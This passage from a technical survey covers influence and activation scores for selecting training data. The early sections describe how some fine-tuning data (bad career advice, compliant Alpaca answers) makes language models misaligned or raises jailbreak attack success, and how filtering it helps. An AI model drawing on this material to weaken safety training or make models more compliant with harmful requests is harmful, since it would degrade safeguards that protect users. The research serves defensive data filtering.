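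Half of each dataset was normal, so a score could do well here just by telling bad examples from normal ones. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) made the task harder by using datasets in which every example was bad. The main dataset contained 5,900 career questions answered with wrong or unsafe advice. If all bad advice were equally harmful, removing any fifth of it would have the same effect.

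To build the target, they had the misaligned model answer each of 44 test questions ten times, and a judge rated the answers. They weighted each answer's gradient by its rating minus the average for that question, so that better and worse answers counted in opposite directions. Like He and colleagues' subtraction, this cancels what good and bad answers have in common.

OLMo 3 7B gave misaligned answers 45% of the time after training on all the career advice. Removing the most influential 20% of the advice lowered this to about 40%, while removing a random 20% made almost no difference. Removing the least influential 20% raised the rate to almost 55%. Each result is an average over 12 runs, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The curvature correction worked slightly better than the gradient cosine, and ranking examples by loss or length hardly worked.

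Some of the top-ranked advice was absurd, such as that a digital strategist should avoid all courses and post at random on social media. One of the lowest-ranked answers merely recommended a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. Clearly wrong and overconfident answers tended to score higher, but when Paulo and colleagues selected data directly for these qualities, the effect on the model was smaller.

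A model trained on only the least influential 5% of the advice still gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, compared with up to 60% for the most influential 5%, so it would be sensible to discard all such data. The experiment is useful because it separates how bad an example looks from how much it affects the model.

Paulo and colleagues mixed equal amounts of bad and good advice and compared their influence function with WildGuard, a model trained to detect harmful content. WildGuard identified the bad advice almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, while the influence function had an AUC of 0.917. Yet removing the 20% of examples that the influence function ranked highest left a slightly less misaligned model than filtering with WildGuard, even though it removed fewer bad examples.

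Scores worked best on the model that produced them. When Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's training data with scores from Qwen or Llama models, the effect was usually smaller than with OLMo's own scores. For career and education advice, some pairs of models ranked the examples in nearly unrelated or opposite orders. In SafeTulu, by contrast, gradients from one small Qwen model helped three model families. The effect of training data on compliance with harmful requests may vary less between models than its effect on whether bad career advice spreads to other subjects.

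### Activations instead of gradients

Concept Influence requires a gradient for every example and an approximate inverse of the curvature matrix. Kowal and colleagues show that removing the curvature correction and then simplifying further leads to scores based on activations alone. One of these, the projection difference, is

v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

where y is the answer in the training data and y′ is the model's own answer to the same prompt x. It estimates how far the training answer would pull the model along the direction v. A still simpler version, the vector filter, omits the model's own answer. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence, not counting the preparation of the curvature matrix, 142 seconds with the projection difference and 57 seconds with the vector filter.

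The simple scores worked well when the training data resembled the unwanted behaviour, as with extreme opinions. The vector filter sometimes failed completely on the dataset of mathematical mistakes, where nothing in the text looks "evil". The activation score from He et al. had also failed on mathematics.

On real data, the vector filter did best. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2 7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of volunteer-written conversations, 2% to 3% of which are toxic. Training on all the data raised a conversational ability score from 38 to 67 and the "evil" score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest also raised ability to 67, but raised the "evil" score only to 0.8. All of these "evil" scores are very low, so the practical benefit is mainly that training needed much less data.

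DataShield applies a similar idea to harmless instruction data. Zhang and colleagues took 100 harmful prompts, each with a compliant answer and a refusal, and defined a compliance direction as the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of answer. An example's score is how far its answer lies from the model's own answer along this direction. They used the activation at the end of the prompt in place of the model's own answer to avoid generating one for every prompt. They took all activations from the layer that best separates compliance from refusal.

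They then removed the top 20% of 10,000 Alpaca examples, trained on the rest, and measured attack success on direct harmful requests. LARF is another method that uses activations.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | No filtering | He and colleagues (gradients) | LARF | DataShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.75 | 23.75 | 17.75 | 15.00 | 14.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.00 | 61.75 | 52.00 | 39.50 | 32.50 |
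| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.50 | 61.75 | 60.25 | 34.75 | 26.75 |

Both activation methods beat the gradient method on every model, by a wide margin on two of them. These differences are much larger than those between SafeTulu and its competitors. However, Zhang and colleagues include no random baseline and report no margins of error. DataShield also had the lowest rates on Dolly, but the published table repeats some rows across models or methods, so those figures are less reliable.

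DataShield also did better than the gradient method at both ends of the ranking. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on the 1,000 Alpaca examples that DataShield scored highest, attack success was 64%, compared with 51% for the gradient method's top 1,000 and 37% for random examples. With the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples, it was 1.5% for DataShield and 30% for the gradient method. Llama Guard, a content filter, was also somewhat useful. Attack success was 44% with the examples it rated most likely to be unsafe and 19% with those it rated least likely.

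Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor results for gradients to noise and to using only the first ten tokens of each answer. SimpleLoRIF uses whole documents, so the second reason would not apply to it. Their objection that gradients take too long to compute would not apply either. Their version of He and colleagues' method needed 3.5 hours for 10,000 examples, compared with half an hour for DataShield, but SimpleLoRIF computed gradients for almost a hundred times as many examples in an hour, using more and faster processors and a much smaller model. Neither group tested its method against the other's. For harmless data that makes a model more compliant, activations currently give better results than gradients, which have been more dependable when the training data and the unwanted behaviour have little in common.

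### Which of the removed examples did the harm

SafeTulu models resist attacks better than models trained with the same amount of data removed at random, so the choice of examples must have mattered. Even so, many of the 188,000 removed examples probably were not bad for safety.

Tulu 3 includes data meant to teach safe behaviour, and the filter removed 39% of the WildJailbreak part and 41% of the WildGuardMix part. Some of the removed examples were plain refusals, such as a one-sentence refusal to help share illegal pornography. Training on these should make a model safer. They probably scored high because a refusal follows the same kind of request as an unsafe answer, and similar inputs produce similar activations, which are one factor in the gradient. When the filter removed the top 20% of the data, the benefit of removing the other examples must have outweighed the harm of losing the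 refusals. At 40% it no longer did, and attack success returned to 39%. Removing the top 20% except for the refusals might have worked even better.

Filtering also changes the mix of the remaining data. The filter removed 8% of NuminaMath, a set of mathematics problems, but 32% of a set of instructions written by people. SafeTulu therefore contained a larger proportion of NuminaMath problems, which could have affected the safety of models trained on it regardless of which individual examples the filter removed. The random baseline does not control for this because it removed about the same share of every component dataset. A better control would randomly remove the same share of each component dataset as the filter did.

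Reddy and colleagues looked for patterns among the removed examples within each part of the dataset. In NuminaMath, the filter removed solutions with a Python error message 1.7 times as often as the average solution. It also disproportionately removed requests for simple Python functions and, in two multilingual collections, conversations in English. They suspect that short, direct tasks reinforce a habit of immediate compliance, but they describe the patterns as only suggestive. Attack success fell after all these examples were removed together, so the drop does not show that error messages in particular make a model less safe. To test that directly, they propose removing only the NuminaMath examples with error messages and training again.

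Reddy and colleagues report no attack success rates from before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much fine-tuning on the full Tulu 3 dataset reduced these models' safety. The removed examples may have weakened the models' existing tendency to refuse, or they may have diluted the safety training data in Tulu 3. In the second case, adding more examples of refusals could have had the same effect as removing a fifth of the data.

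## Pruning a training set when there is no target task

A developer may want a smaller dataset that trains an equally good model, without having any particular errors or unwanted behaviour in mind. This should be possible, because the thousandth photograph of a truck improves an image classifier less than the tenth. The baseline for any method is a random subset of the same size, which is quick to choose and roughly keeps the proportions of the original data.

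There are two ways to use gradients to choose which examples to keep. One is to score each example separately and keep those the model could learn most from. The other is to look for a small subset whose weighted sum of gradients approximates the gradient of the full dataset. Training on that subset should change the parameters much as training on everything would.

### Keeping the longest gradients

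Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, proposed a score called GraNd, the expected length of an example's gradient early in training:

GraNd(z) = E ‖g(z)‖

The expectation is an average over networks that start from different random parameters. The argument for the score is that leaving an example with a short gradient out of a training step changes the loss on other examples very little. Leaving z out of the step changes the loss on another example z′ by about η g(z) · g(z′), and a dot product can't be larger than the product of the two lengths. A long gradient doesn't guarantee a large effect, and Paul and colleagues acknowledge that long gradients may cancel out and contribute little.

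Their cheaper substitute, EL2N, is the expected length of the error vector, the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer:

EL2N(z) = E ‖p − y‖

An example's gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of the model's raw outputs, one per class, where each weight is the error for that class. If these output gradients are about equally long and at right angles to one another, the length of the example's gradient is proportional to the length of the error vector. EL2N uses the length of the error vector, so it needs only the model's predictions.

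Paul and colleagues computed EL2N scores a few passes into training, averaged them over ten runs, and discarded the lowest-scoring half of CIFAR-10. Test accuracy rose slightly. On CIFAR-100, they could discard a quarter of the images, with no loss of accuracy according to one part of the paper and a loss of one percentage point according to another. Scores from a single network worked less well. Ten runs of 20 passes each take as much computation as one full run of 200 passes, so this pruning saves time only for someone who trains several models on the pruned data.

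*DeepCore* (Guo, Zhao and Bai, 2022) compared GraNd with random selection on CIFAR-10 over a wide range of subset sizes. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. A network trained on all the images reached 95.6%.

| Share kept | Random | Highest GraNd |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 10% | 75.7 | 52.7 |
| 20% | 87.1 | 78.2 |
| 30% | 90.2 | 91.2 |
| 40% | 92.1 | 93.7 |
| 50% | 93.3 | 94.6 |
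| 90% | 95.2 | 95.5 |

GraNd helped only when at least 30% of the images remained, and then by 1.6 points at most. Training on a random half of CIFAR-10 already gives 93.3% accuracy, which leaves little to gain. The losses when few images remained were much larger than the gains. Paul and colleagues saw a similar collapse and suspect that a small set of the hardest images leaves out whole kinds of image that appear in the test set.

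### Scores from the wrong checkpoint

More surprisingly, in the first version of the Data Diet paper, selecting examples by GraNd scores from untrained networks seemed to give clearly better subsets than random selection. This would mean that useful examples can be identified before the network has learned anything.

Kirsch (2023), in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?*, suspected that these scores mostly reflect the length of the input. An untrained linear classifier makes an error of about the same size on every example, so the gradient length varies only with the input length, as it did for the mislabelled point C at weights (0, 0). On CIFAR-10, the rankings by score and by input length correlated strongly in three separate implementations.

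Kirsch repeated the pruning experiment with an updated copy of the original code and with a new implementation. Neither input length nor GraNd at initialisation beat random selection in either version. GraNd and EL2N scores from pass 20, or the equivalent point in a shorter run, did work. If the original result had been right, researchers could have pruned data by input length with almost no computation.

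The cause was a bug in a software library. The original code requested checkpoint 0, the untrained network, but the library treated 0 as a missing checkpoint number and loaded the latest checkpoint instead. The supposedly untrained networks had in fact finished training. The library's developers fixed the bug in April 2021, but Paul and colleagues did not know about it and had not rerun their experiments. They published a corrected version in 2023.

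Even a pretrained model needs some training on the task before its scores are useful for pruning. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2022), in *BERT on a Data Diet*, fine-tuned BERT on AG's News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, and on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. Selecting examples by their scores from the first training steps could do worse than selecting at random, partly because the highest-scoring MNLI examples had a very uneven mix of labels. The scores became usable after about one pass over the data. High-scoring subsets of MNLI still did worse than random subsets until they contained 60% of the data, but on AG's News even small high-scoring subsets did better than random ones.

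### Whether to keep or remove them

At a single checkpoint, GraNd ranks examples in the same order as self-influence, which is used to detect label errors. Pruning with GraNd discards the examples with the smallest gradients, while label cleaning discards those with the largest, so at most one of them can be right for a given dataset.

The top of the ranking does contain labeling errors. Fayyaz and colleagues show an article about the rapper Snoop Dogg joining a college football team's practice, which is among the examples with the highest EL2N scores in AG's News. It is labeled "Business", but the model predicted "Sports".

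A small share of wrong labels matters more as more of the data is pruned. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong and all of these examples score highest. They make up 20% of the highest-scoring half of the data and 50% of the highest-scoring fifth.

Paul and colleagues tested this by sorting CIFAR-10 by EL2N and training on different 40% slices of the ranking. With the original labels, accuracy improved as the slice moved towards harder images, but the best slice left out about 500 of the hardest, or 1% of the dataset. When they randomized 10% of the labels, the best slice left out more of the hardest images. Fayyaz and colleagues found something similar on MNLI, where a model trained on the highest-scoring 70% without the top 4% (66% of the data) did better than one trained on everything. This fits the results of Bejan and colleagues, who found that removing examples with high self-influence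 hurt performance on the fairly clean TriviaQA and helped on the noisy Paracrawl.

Even when every label is correct, the best examples to keep depend on how much data there is. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) analysed this case for a simple linear classifier in *Beyond neural scaling laws*. When there are many examples per parameter, it does best to keep those closest to the boundary between the classes, because the classifier learns the easy ones without difficulty. When examples are scarce, the easy ones are more useful, because they show roughly where the boundary is and the classifier would overfit the hard ones. A network trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 chosen by EL2N showed the same reversal. The theory also predicts that, if one prunes a larger share as the original dataset grows, error can fall much faster with the number of examples kept than it does under random selection.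 This requires a good score, and most of the ten that Sorscher and colleagues tried on ImageNet performed poorly.

The third condition is how much of the data is removed. In *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?*, Liu and Han (2026) kept the 5% of CIFAR-10 with the highest EL2N scores and got 15.0% accuracy, where guessing gives 10%. The worst of 30 random subsets of that size gave 55.5%. Their scores came from networks trained for only one pass over the data, but with scores from pass 20, EL2N was still 26 to 30 points below random selection at small subset sizes. In *Coverage-centric Coreset Selection for High Pruning Rates*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues also report that keeping the top-scoring examples does worse than random selection when little data remains.

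Keeping the examples with the longest gradients is therefore reasonable when the labels are reliable, the data is plentiful and at least about a third of it will remain, though it is still sensible to drop the top few per cent. When the labels are noisy, the top-ranked examples should be dropped. When data is scarce or the subset will be very small, easy or random examples are the better choice. Because nobody knows the noise level in advance, Paul and colleagues suggest using a validation set to choose which part of the ranking to keep.

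A score can also combine difficulty with the uncertainty of the model's predictions to distinguish hard examples from wrong ones, as *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty* (2025) does. With 20% of CIFAR-100's labels randomly wrong, pruning half the dataset this way left only 116 of the 10,000 mislabelled images, while random selection would have kept about 5,000. This probably works because the model's predictions for a mislabelled truck stay confident and consistent, while its predictions for a difficult truck vary. Label errors that are consistent with each other would be harder to separate this way.

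### Matching the gradient of the full dataset

Scoring examples one at a time ignores redundancy. Two near-duplicates with long gradients both score high, although one of them would do. Gradient matching instead looks for a small set S and weights w that minimise

‖ Σᵢ g(zᵢ) − Σⱼ wⱼ g(zⱼ) ‖

where i runs over the whole dataset and j over S. Trying every possible subset would take far too long, so the practical methods add one example at a time.

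*Coresets for Data-efficient Training of Machine Learning Models* (Mirzasoleiman, Bilmes and Leskovec, 2019) introduced CRAIG, which minimises an upper bound on this error. The bound is the sum of the distances between each example's gradient and that of its nearest representative in S. At each step, CRAIG adds to S the example that reduces this sum most. Like CRUST, the later method for noisy labels, it weights each chosen example by the number of examples it represents.

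GradMatch reduces the matching error directly. According to *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (2025), it uses orthogonal matching pursuit, which at each step adds the example that best accounts for the part of the full gradient still missing, then refits the weights. GradMatch also penalizes large weights.

Take four examples with the gradients (4, 0), (4, 2), (5, −1) and (−1, 3), which add up to (12, 4), and suppose we can keep two. CRAIG first picks (4, 0), which is closest to the rest, and then (−1, 3), which (4, 0) represents badly. The first stands for three examples and the second only for itself:

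3 × (4, 0) + 1 × (−1, 3) = (11, 3)

The error is 1.41, within the bound of 3.41. Refitting the weights to 3⅓ and 1⅓ gives exactly (12, 4). An exact match is easy here because there are two weights for two numbers, but a real gradient has far more entries than the subset has members. The weights are essential because without them the two gradients add up to (3, 3), which points 27 degrees away from the full gradient.

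For logistic regression and similar models, the distance between two inputs limits the difference between their gradients at any parameter values, so CRAIG can select a subset once, before training. Mirzasoleiman, Bilmes and Leskovec proved that training on this subset converges close to the full-data solution in the same number of passes. They reported speed-ups of up to six times for logistic regression and three times for neural networks.

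A neural network's gradients change during training, so a fixed subset goes out of date. *GRACE* (2026) objects to selecting language-model data once before training for this reason, and proposes updating the selection as the model changes. GradMatch reselects every few passes and saves time by using only last-layer gradients. *KAKURENBO* (2023) points out that the model still sees only the same limited subset between selections.

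In the DeepCore comparison, neither method did well. With 10% of CIFAR-10, CRAIG reached 60.2% accuracy and GradMatch 61.5%, against 75.7% for random selection. With half the data, CRAIG matched random selection at 93.3%, and GradMatch reached 92.9%. However, Liu and Han later found that DeepCore's code had dropped the weights, so training counted every example in both methods' subsets equally. With the weights restored, both still ranked near the bottom of eleven methods on Tiny ImageNet, well below random selection. The bug made the original comparison unfair, but it does not seem to be the main reason for the poor results.

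### Matching within a batch

Selecting from each training batch, rather than from the whole dataset, keeps the gradients up to date. Balles, Archambeau and Zappella (2023), in *A Negative Result on Gradient Matching for Selective Backprop*, tried this with last-layer gradients, whose dot products they could compute from errors and activations with almost no extra work. Training on only part of each batch could reduce the work of the backward pass, which computes the gradients and accounts for about two thirds of the computation in a training step. On five combinations of model and dataset, gradient matching did at least as well as picking the examples with the highest loss, and it was more robust when 10% of the labels were random. But it did not consistently beat picking a random part of the batch, even though its subsets had gradients closer to that of the whole dataset than random subsets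 did, at least in the untrained networks where they measured this.

Similar methods have since been developed for language models. *Influential Language Data Selection via Gradient Trajectory Pursuit* (2024) matches compressed gradients at several checkpoints instead of one. TAGCOS (2024) clusters instruction data by gradient to choose a varied subset without a target task. CoLM selects examples within batches. *Minibatch Selection for Language Models via Partition Matroid Constrained Gradient Matching* (2026) explains that CoLM also rescales the gradients as the Adam optimiser does.

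*Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the disappointing results. Matching the batch's gradient perfectly only reproduces the step that training on the whole batch would have taken, including its random noise. Each example is also part of the batch, so its similarity to itself counts toward its score.

The four gradients above show the second problem. The example with gradient (−1, 3) conflicts with the other three, whose mean is (4.33, 0.33), since its dot product with that mean is −3.33. But its dot product with the mean of all four, (3, 1), is 0, so it looks neutral, because the example itself contributes a quarter of that mean. In a batch of B examples, comparing an example with the batch mean adds its squared gradient length, divided by B, to its score. The squared length is the example's self-influence, so the method favours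 examples with long gradients, which may be mislabelled.

Their method, LOOM, compares each example only with the others in its batch:

cⱼ = (1 / (B − 1)) Σ g(zᵢ) · g(zⱼ), summed over all i other than j

On average, cⱼ equals the dot product of the example's gradient with the gradient of the whole training distribution. LOOM then builds a weighted subset greedily, adding only examples whose gradients agree with what the subset still lacks, so it would leave out (−1, 3), which CRAIG picked second. Chen and colleagues also show, in a simplified model, that the best half of a batch can give a more accurate step than the whole batch if the average signal-to-noise ratio in that half is more than twice the harmonic mean of the ratio over the batch. This requires some examples to be much noisier than others. In their fine-tuning data, the average was between 2 and 6 times the harmonic mean, and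 it was close to 2 times for ScienceQA, whose questions are short and uniform.

They fine-tuned models on four tasks covering general knowledge, science, mathematics and code. At every step, each method chose 64 of 128 examples. The table gives the average score over the tasks, with four seeds each.

| Examples used from each batch | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| All 128 | 54.2 | 68.5 |
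| Random 64 | 52.6 | 66.8 |
| CRAIG | 53.4 | 67.7 |
| GradMatch | 53.7 | 68.1 |
| CoLM | 54.2 | 68.5 |
| LOOM | 56.5 | 70.9 |

The older matching methods beat a random half of the batch but never the whole batch, as the explanation predicts. When Chen and colleagues put each example's comparison with itself back into LOOM, Llama's score fell to 53.7, so removing that comparison accounts for the gain.

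LOOM uses more compute than training on the random half, because it computes gradients for all 128 examples instead of 64, so the fair comparison is with training on the whole batch. A LOOM step takes about 5% longer than an ordinary one, but LOOM reached ordinary training's final score in 60% of the time. It did just as well when it kept all 128 examples and only changed their weights, scoring 56.6 on Llama. The benefit therefore comes from giving noisy examples less weight, and these results provide little evidence about whether a smaller dataset would be enough.

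Chen and colleagues also replaced 20% of the responses with responses to other prompts. Wrong responses made up 29.8% of the examples that CRAIG selected and 27.5% of those that GradMatch selected, both worse than the 20% expected by chance. For LOOM, the figure was 3.6%. A response to a different prompt agrees with almost nothing else in the batch, so this kind of error is easy to detect. Chen and colleagues note that near-copies in one batch support each other. A repeated mistake could therefore go undetected. Their main tests also used training data from much the same source as the test data. When the sources differed, a method with examples of the target task could do better.

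### Random selection at equal cost

Most comparisons use subsets of equal size and ignore the time spent choosing them. Liu and Han measured both selection and training time on one machine. They set eight time limits each for CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and let every method use its best combination of subset size and number of passes. In all 16 cases, the winner was a method that does not score examples: a random subset with equal numbers from each class, a fresh random subset for every pass, or the full dataset for fewer passes. CRAIG and GradMatch did not win even though Liu and Han did not count their selection time.

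The scoring methods have to go through the whole dataset before they can discard any of it, which takes about as long whether they keep a small subset or a large one. Herding, which picks examples whose average activations match those of their class, was the strongest method at small sizes on Tiny ImageNet. With 10% of the data, it beat random selection by 3.9 points but took 2.65 times as long. A random subset of 14% would have been as accurate, and training on a random 30% would have taken no longer than Herding did.

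On ImageNet, with about 18 hours of computing, training on all the data for fewer passes gave 66.2% accuracy, training on a random subset gave 65.8%, and Herding gave 64.1%. For Herding, selection took 5.5 of those hours.

Okanovic and Waleffe (2023), in *Repeated Random Sampling for Minimizing the Time-to-Accuracy of Learning*, had already found that drawing a new random subset for each pass reaches a given accuracy sooner than thirty methods for pruning or condensing data. Reusing a selected subset for many training runs spreads out the computation needed to select it, but a random subset can be reused too, so only better accuracy can justify using a selection method. Any gain in accuracy may depend on how the model is trained. According to *Rethinking Coreset Selection*, random selection does at least as well as existing methods when the labels are probabilities over all the classes instead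 of a single class.

These benchmarks cover image classifiers, mostly trained from scratch. For language models, *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that selecting difficult examples works best with a large budget, while similarity to the target matters more when the training and test data differ. This agrees with the theory of Sorscher and colleagues, but it doesn't show that difficult examples are worth the compute needed to find them.

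### Rare groups

Unusual examples tend to have large gradients, so pruning with GraNd or EL2N should protect rare groups to some extent. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) found that subsets of difficult examples usually gave higher accuracy on the worst-served group than easy or random ones. In one test with a very small subset, this accuracy was 40.5% with randomly chosen examples and 68.5% with the examples that had the highest EL2N scores. It was 88.6% with a random subset containing equal numbers from each group, so using group labels helped more than using the score. The advantage of difficult examples shrank or disappeared in the smallest subsets, where accuracy dropped for everyone.

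*DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) measures accuracy on the worst class instead of the average. GraNd and EL2N were among the methods that hurt it least, though none did well. A score based on how much the model's predictions fluctuate had arguably the best average accuracy on CIFAR-100 with one network, but it removed entire classes when only 10% of the data was kept. Average accuracy didn't reveal this because the removed classes were the hardest ones.

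Gradient matching has a different risk, which is that it can leave out rare groups. A rare group contributes little to the total gradient, so a small subset can match the total well without it. If we could keep only one of the four gradients, CRAIG would choose (4, 0) and lose (−1, 3). When Chen and colleagues pooled their four training sets, LOOM gave too little weight to the mathematics problems, which made up 5% of the data. They fixed this by comparing examples only with others from the same source. They warn that LOOM could also suppress minority dialects and uncommon viewpoints, for which there may be no source labels.

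Vysogorets and colleagues recommend deciding how many examples to keep from each class, then choosing those examples at random. They illustrate this with two equally common classes on a line, one twice as spread out as the other. The boundary with the lowest average error misclassifies 4.8% of the compact class and 12.1% of the spread-out one. Keeping twice as many examples of the spread-out class moves the boundary so that both error rates are 9.1%, and raises the average error by less than a percentage point. For real datasets, they train a model once on all the data and set larger quotas for the classes on which it makes more mistakes.

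## Choosing training data for a target task

A developer who knows what task a model will perform can select training data for it, using a few solved examples of the task as the target set. The developer keeps the candidates whose gradients are most similar to those of the target set, whereas safety filtering discards the candidates most similar to its own target set.

*LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a method for instruction tuning, in which a language model learns from requests paired with good answers. For each of several tests, the researchers searched a pool of about 270,000 such pairs from four public collections for the 5% that would help most.

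### How LESS ranks the candidates

TracIn adds up gradient comparisons over checkpoints from the training run. When the aim is to choose the data, that run has not happened yet, and its checkpoints would depend on the choice. LESS gets around this with a short warm-up run on random data:

1. Fine-tune the model for four passes on a random 5% of the pool, and save a checkpoint after each pass.
2. At each checkpoint, compute the gradient of every candidate and convert it into the step that the Adam optimiser would take.
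3. Compress each step to 8,192 numbers.
4. Compute and compress the gradients of the target examples, without the Adam conversion, and average them within each subtask, such as one language or one school subject.
5. Take the cosine between each candidate's step and each subtask's average gradient, and add up the cosines over the four checkpoints, weighted by the learning rate.
6. Score each candidate by its highest total over the subtasks, and train on the top 5%.

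LESS uses the cosine because the dot product favours short answers, as He and colleagues also found.

Two methods together make the gradients small enough to store. The first, LoRA, freezes the model's weights and trains only an adapter, which consists of a pair of thin matrices added to each chosen weight matrix. For Llama 2 7B, the adapter has 135 million parameters, about 2% of the model's size, but four gradients of that length for every candidate would still fill about 290 terabytes. The second method, random projection, as in SimpleLoRIF, shrinks the store to 17.7 gigabytes but adds some random error to the cosines. Projecting to 1,024 numbers instead of 8,192 lowered the average test score from 49.7 to 48.4.

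The Adam conversion is needed because the gradient dot product describes plain gradient descent. For every parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares. Leaving out some small corrections, it then takes the step

θ_new = θ − η m / √v

Adam divides by √v, which enlarges the steps for parameters whose gradients are usually small. Suppose a model has two parameters with typical gradient sizes of 10 and 0.5. If we ignore earlier gradients in m, a candidate with the gradient (4, 0.5) produces a step proportional to (0.4, 1). For a target gradient of (1, −1), the plain dot product is 3.5, so the candidate looks helpful. With Adam's step it is −0.6, so training on the candidate would raise the target loss. The target gradient needs no conversion, because the change in loss is the target gradient times the step, whatever rule produced the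 step.

Converting gradients to Adam steps made only a modest difference. With a warm-up on the whole pool, the average score was 46.0 for random selection, 49.7 for selection by plain gradients, and 50.5 for selection by Adam steps, so most of the gain over random selection came from comparing gradients, even without the conversion.

The warm-up mattered more. Selecting data with gradients from the original model, before any instruction tuning, gave a score of 46.2, no better than random selection. A warm-up on 5% of the pool raised the score to 49.3 with all four checkpoints and to 47.8 with only one. Fayyaz and colleagues had found that pruning scores for BERT needed a similar warm-up.

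### The original results

Xia and colleagues tested LESS on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects), TyDiQA (questions about passages in nine languages) and BBH (difficult reasoning problems). The target sets contained 9 to 285 examples. The table gives test scores for models trained on data selected using their own gradients.

| Test | Model | No fine-tuning | Random 5% | LESS 5% | All data |
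|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 2 7B | 45.6 | 46.5 | 50.2 | 51.6 |
| MMLU | Llama 2 13B | 55.3 | 53.4 | 54.0 | 54.5 |
| MMLU | Mistral 7B | 62.4 | 60.0 | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| TyDiQA | Llama 2 7B | 46.4 | 52.7 | 56.2 | 54.0 |
| TyDiQA | Llama 2 13B | 53.1 | 53.0 | 54.6 | 54.3 |
| TyDiQA | Mistral 7B | 49.6 | 56.9 | 60.3 | 57.7 |
| BBH | Llama 2 7B | 38.3 | 38.9 | 41.5 | 43.2 |
| BBH | Llama 2 13B | 46.2 | 47.0 | 50.6 | 50.8 |
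| BBH | Mistral 7B | 54.9 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 53.0 |

Xia and colleagues describe the gain over random selection as 2 to 5 points. In the table it ranges from 0.6 to 3.7 points, and it reached 4.8 when Llama 2 7B was used to select the data for Mistral. LESS also beat training on the whole pool in five of the nine cases. But on MMLU, the two stronger models did best without any fine-tuning, so good selection only reduced how much fine-tuning lowered their scores.

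Keeping only 5% of the pool is also the wrong choice when much of it suits the task. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the 5% selected by LESS gave a score of 21.0 and a random 5% gave 17.0, but training on the whole pool gave 30.5 because it contained many similar worked solutions.

Similarity measures that take less compute did much worse in these tests. Selecting by word overlap was at most about one point better than random selection, and selecting by similarity between activations at each text's last token was worse than random on all three tests. One Bengali reading question illustrates a possible reason. Word overlap and activation similarity both selected other Bengali texts, such as examples for detecting hate speech, while LESS selected an English example that also required answering a question from a passage.

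### Activations on larger pools

In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) doubted that such results would hold at the scale of real projects, which often train on hundreds of thousands of examples or more. They collected 5.8 million examples from the sources behind Tulu 2, the predecessor of Tulu 3, and compared nine selection methods.

The best method, RDS+, uses no gradients. It represents each text by the average of the model's last-layer activations over all tokens, giving later tokens more weight, and picks candidates whose averages have high cosine similarity to those of the target examples. This average summarizes a text better than the last token's activations, which Xia and colleagues had used.

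Ivison and colleagues selected 10,000 of the 5.8 million examples separately for each of seven tests. RDS+ averaged 50.5 across the tests, compared with about 41 for random selection. Methods that select examples by their loss did worse than random, and some methods did worse with the large pool than with a small one. Ivison and colleagues did not run LESS on the large pool because it required too much compute. Xia and colleagues had needed 48 hours on an A100 graphics processor to compute gradients for 270,000 candidates, and at that rate 5.8 million would take about 1,000 hours.

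The only direct comparison used a pool of 200,000 examples, where RDS+ averaged 46.4, LESS 44.2 and random selection 41 to 42. Most of the gap between RDS+ and LESS comes from Codex, a set of Python programming problems on which RDS+ scored 31.8, random selection 27.0 and LESS 19.6. On the other six tests, the averages of RDS+ and LESS were less than a point apart, and LESS was well ahead on TyDiQA, with 57.5 against 52.3. Each score comes from a single training run. The main reason to prefer RDS+ over gradients is therefore that it needs less compute, more than that it selects better data.

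When Ivison and colleagues counted the compute used for both selection and training, even RDS+ clearly beat random selection at equal total compute only when it selected about 326,000 examples or more. For smaller datasets, training on more randomly selected data could work as well.

### Ten bands of distance

These two studies differ in whether they use gradients or activations, which pool they select from, how much data they select, and how they turn similarities into a selection. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) varied one of these things at a time, using a pool of about 198,000 examples sampled from Tulu 2. It represented each text by LESS gradients, RDS+ activations, or the output of a small embedding model, which converts a text into numbers that reflect its meaning.

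They first tested whether similarity to the target set predicts how useful examples are for training. For each representation, they ranked the pool by similarity to the target set, divided the ranking into ten bands, and trained Llama 2 7B separately on 500 examples from each band. If the similarity is informative, the loss on the target set should rise steadily from the nearest band to the farthest.

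When distance was measured with gradients, the loss rose with distance on all five tests. Activations and embeddings showed little or no consistent relation between distance and loss, and the farthest band sometimes gave the lowest loss. Gradients also predicted the loss well for four newer models and for a second pool. This is good evidence for the first-order estimate behind these scores, since it held up over whole training runs, not just single steps. But Nayak and colleagues measured the loss on the same 8 to 81 examples that had guided the selection, so the experiment does not show how well the improvement carries over to new examples of the task.

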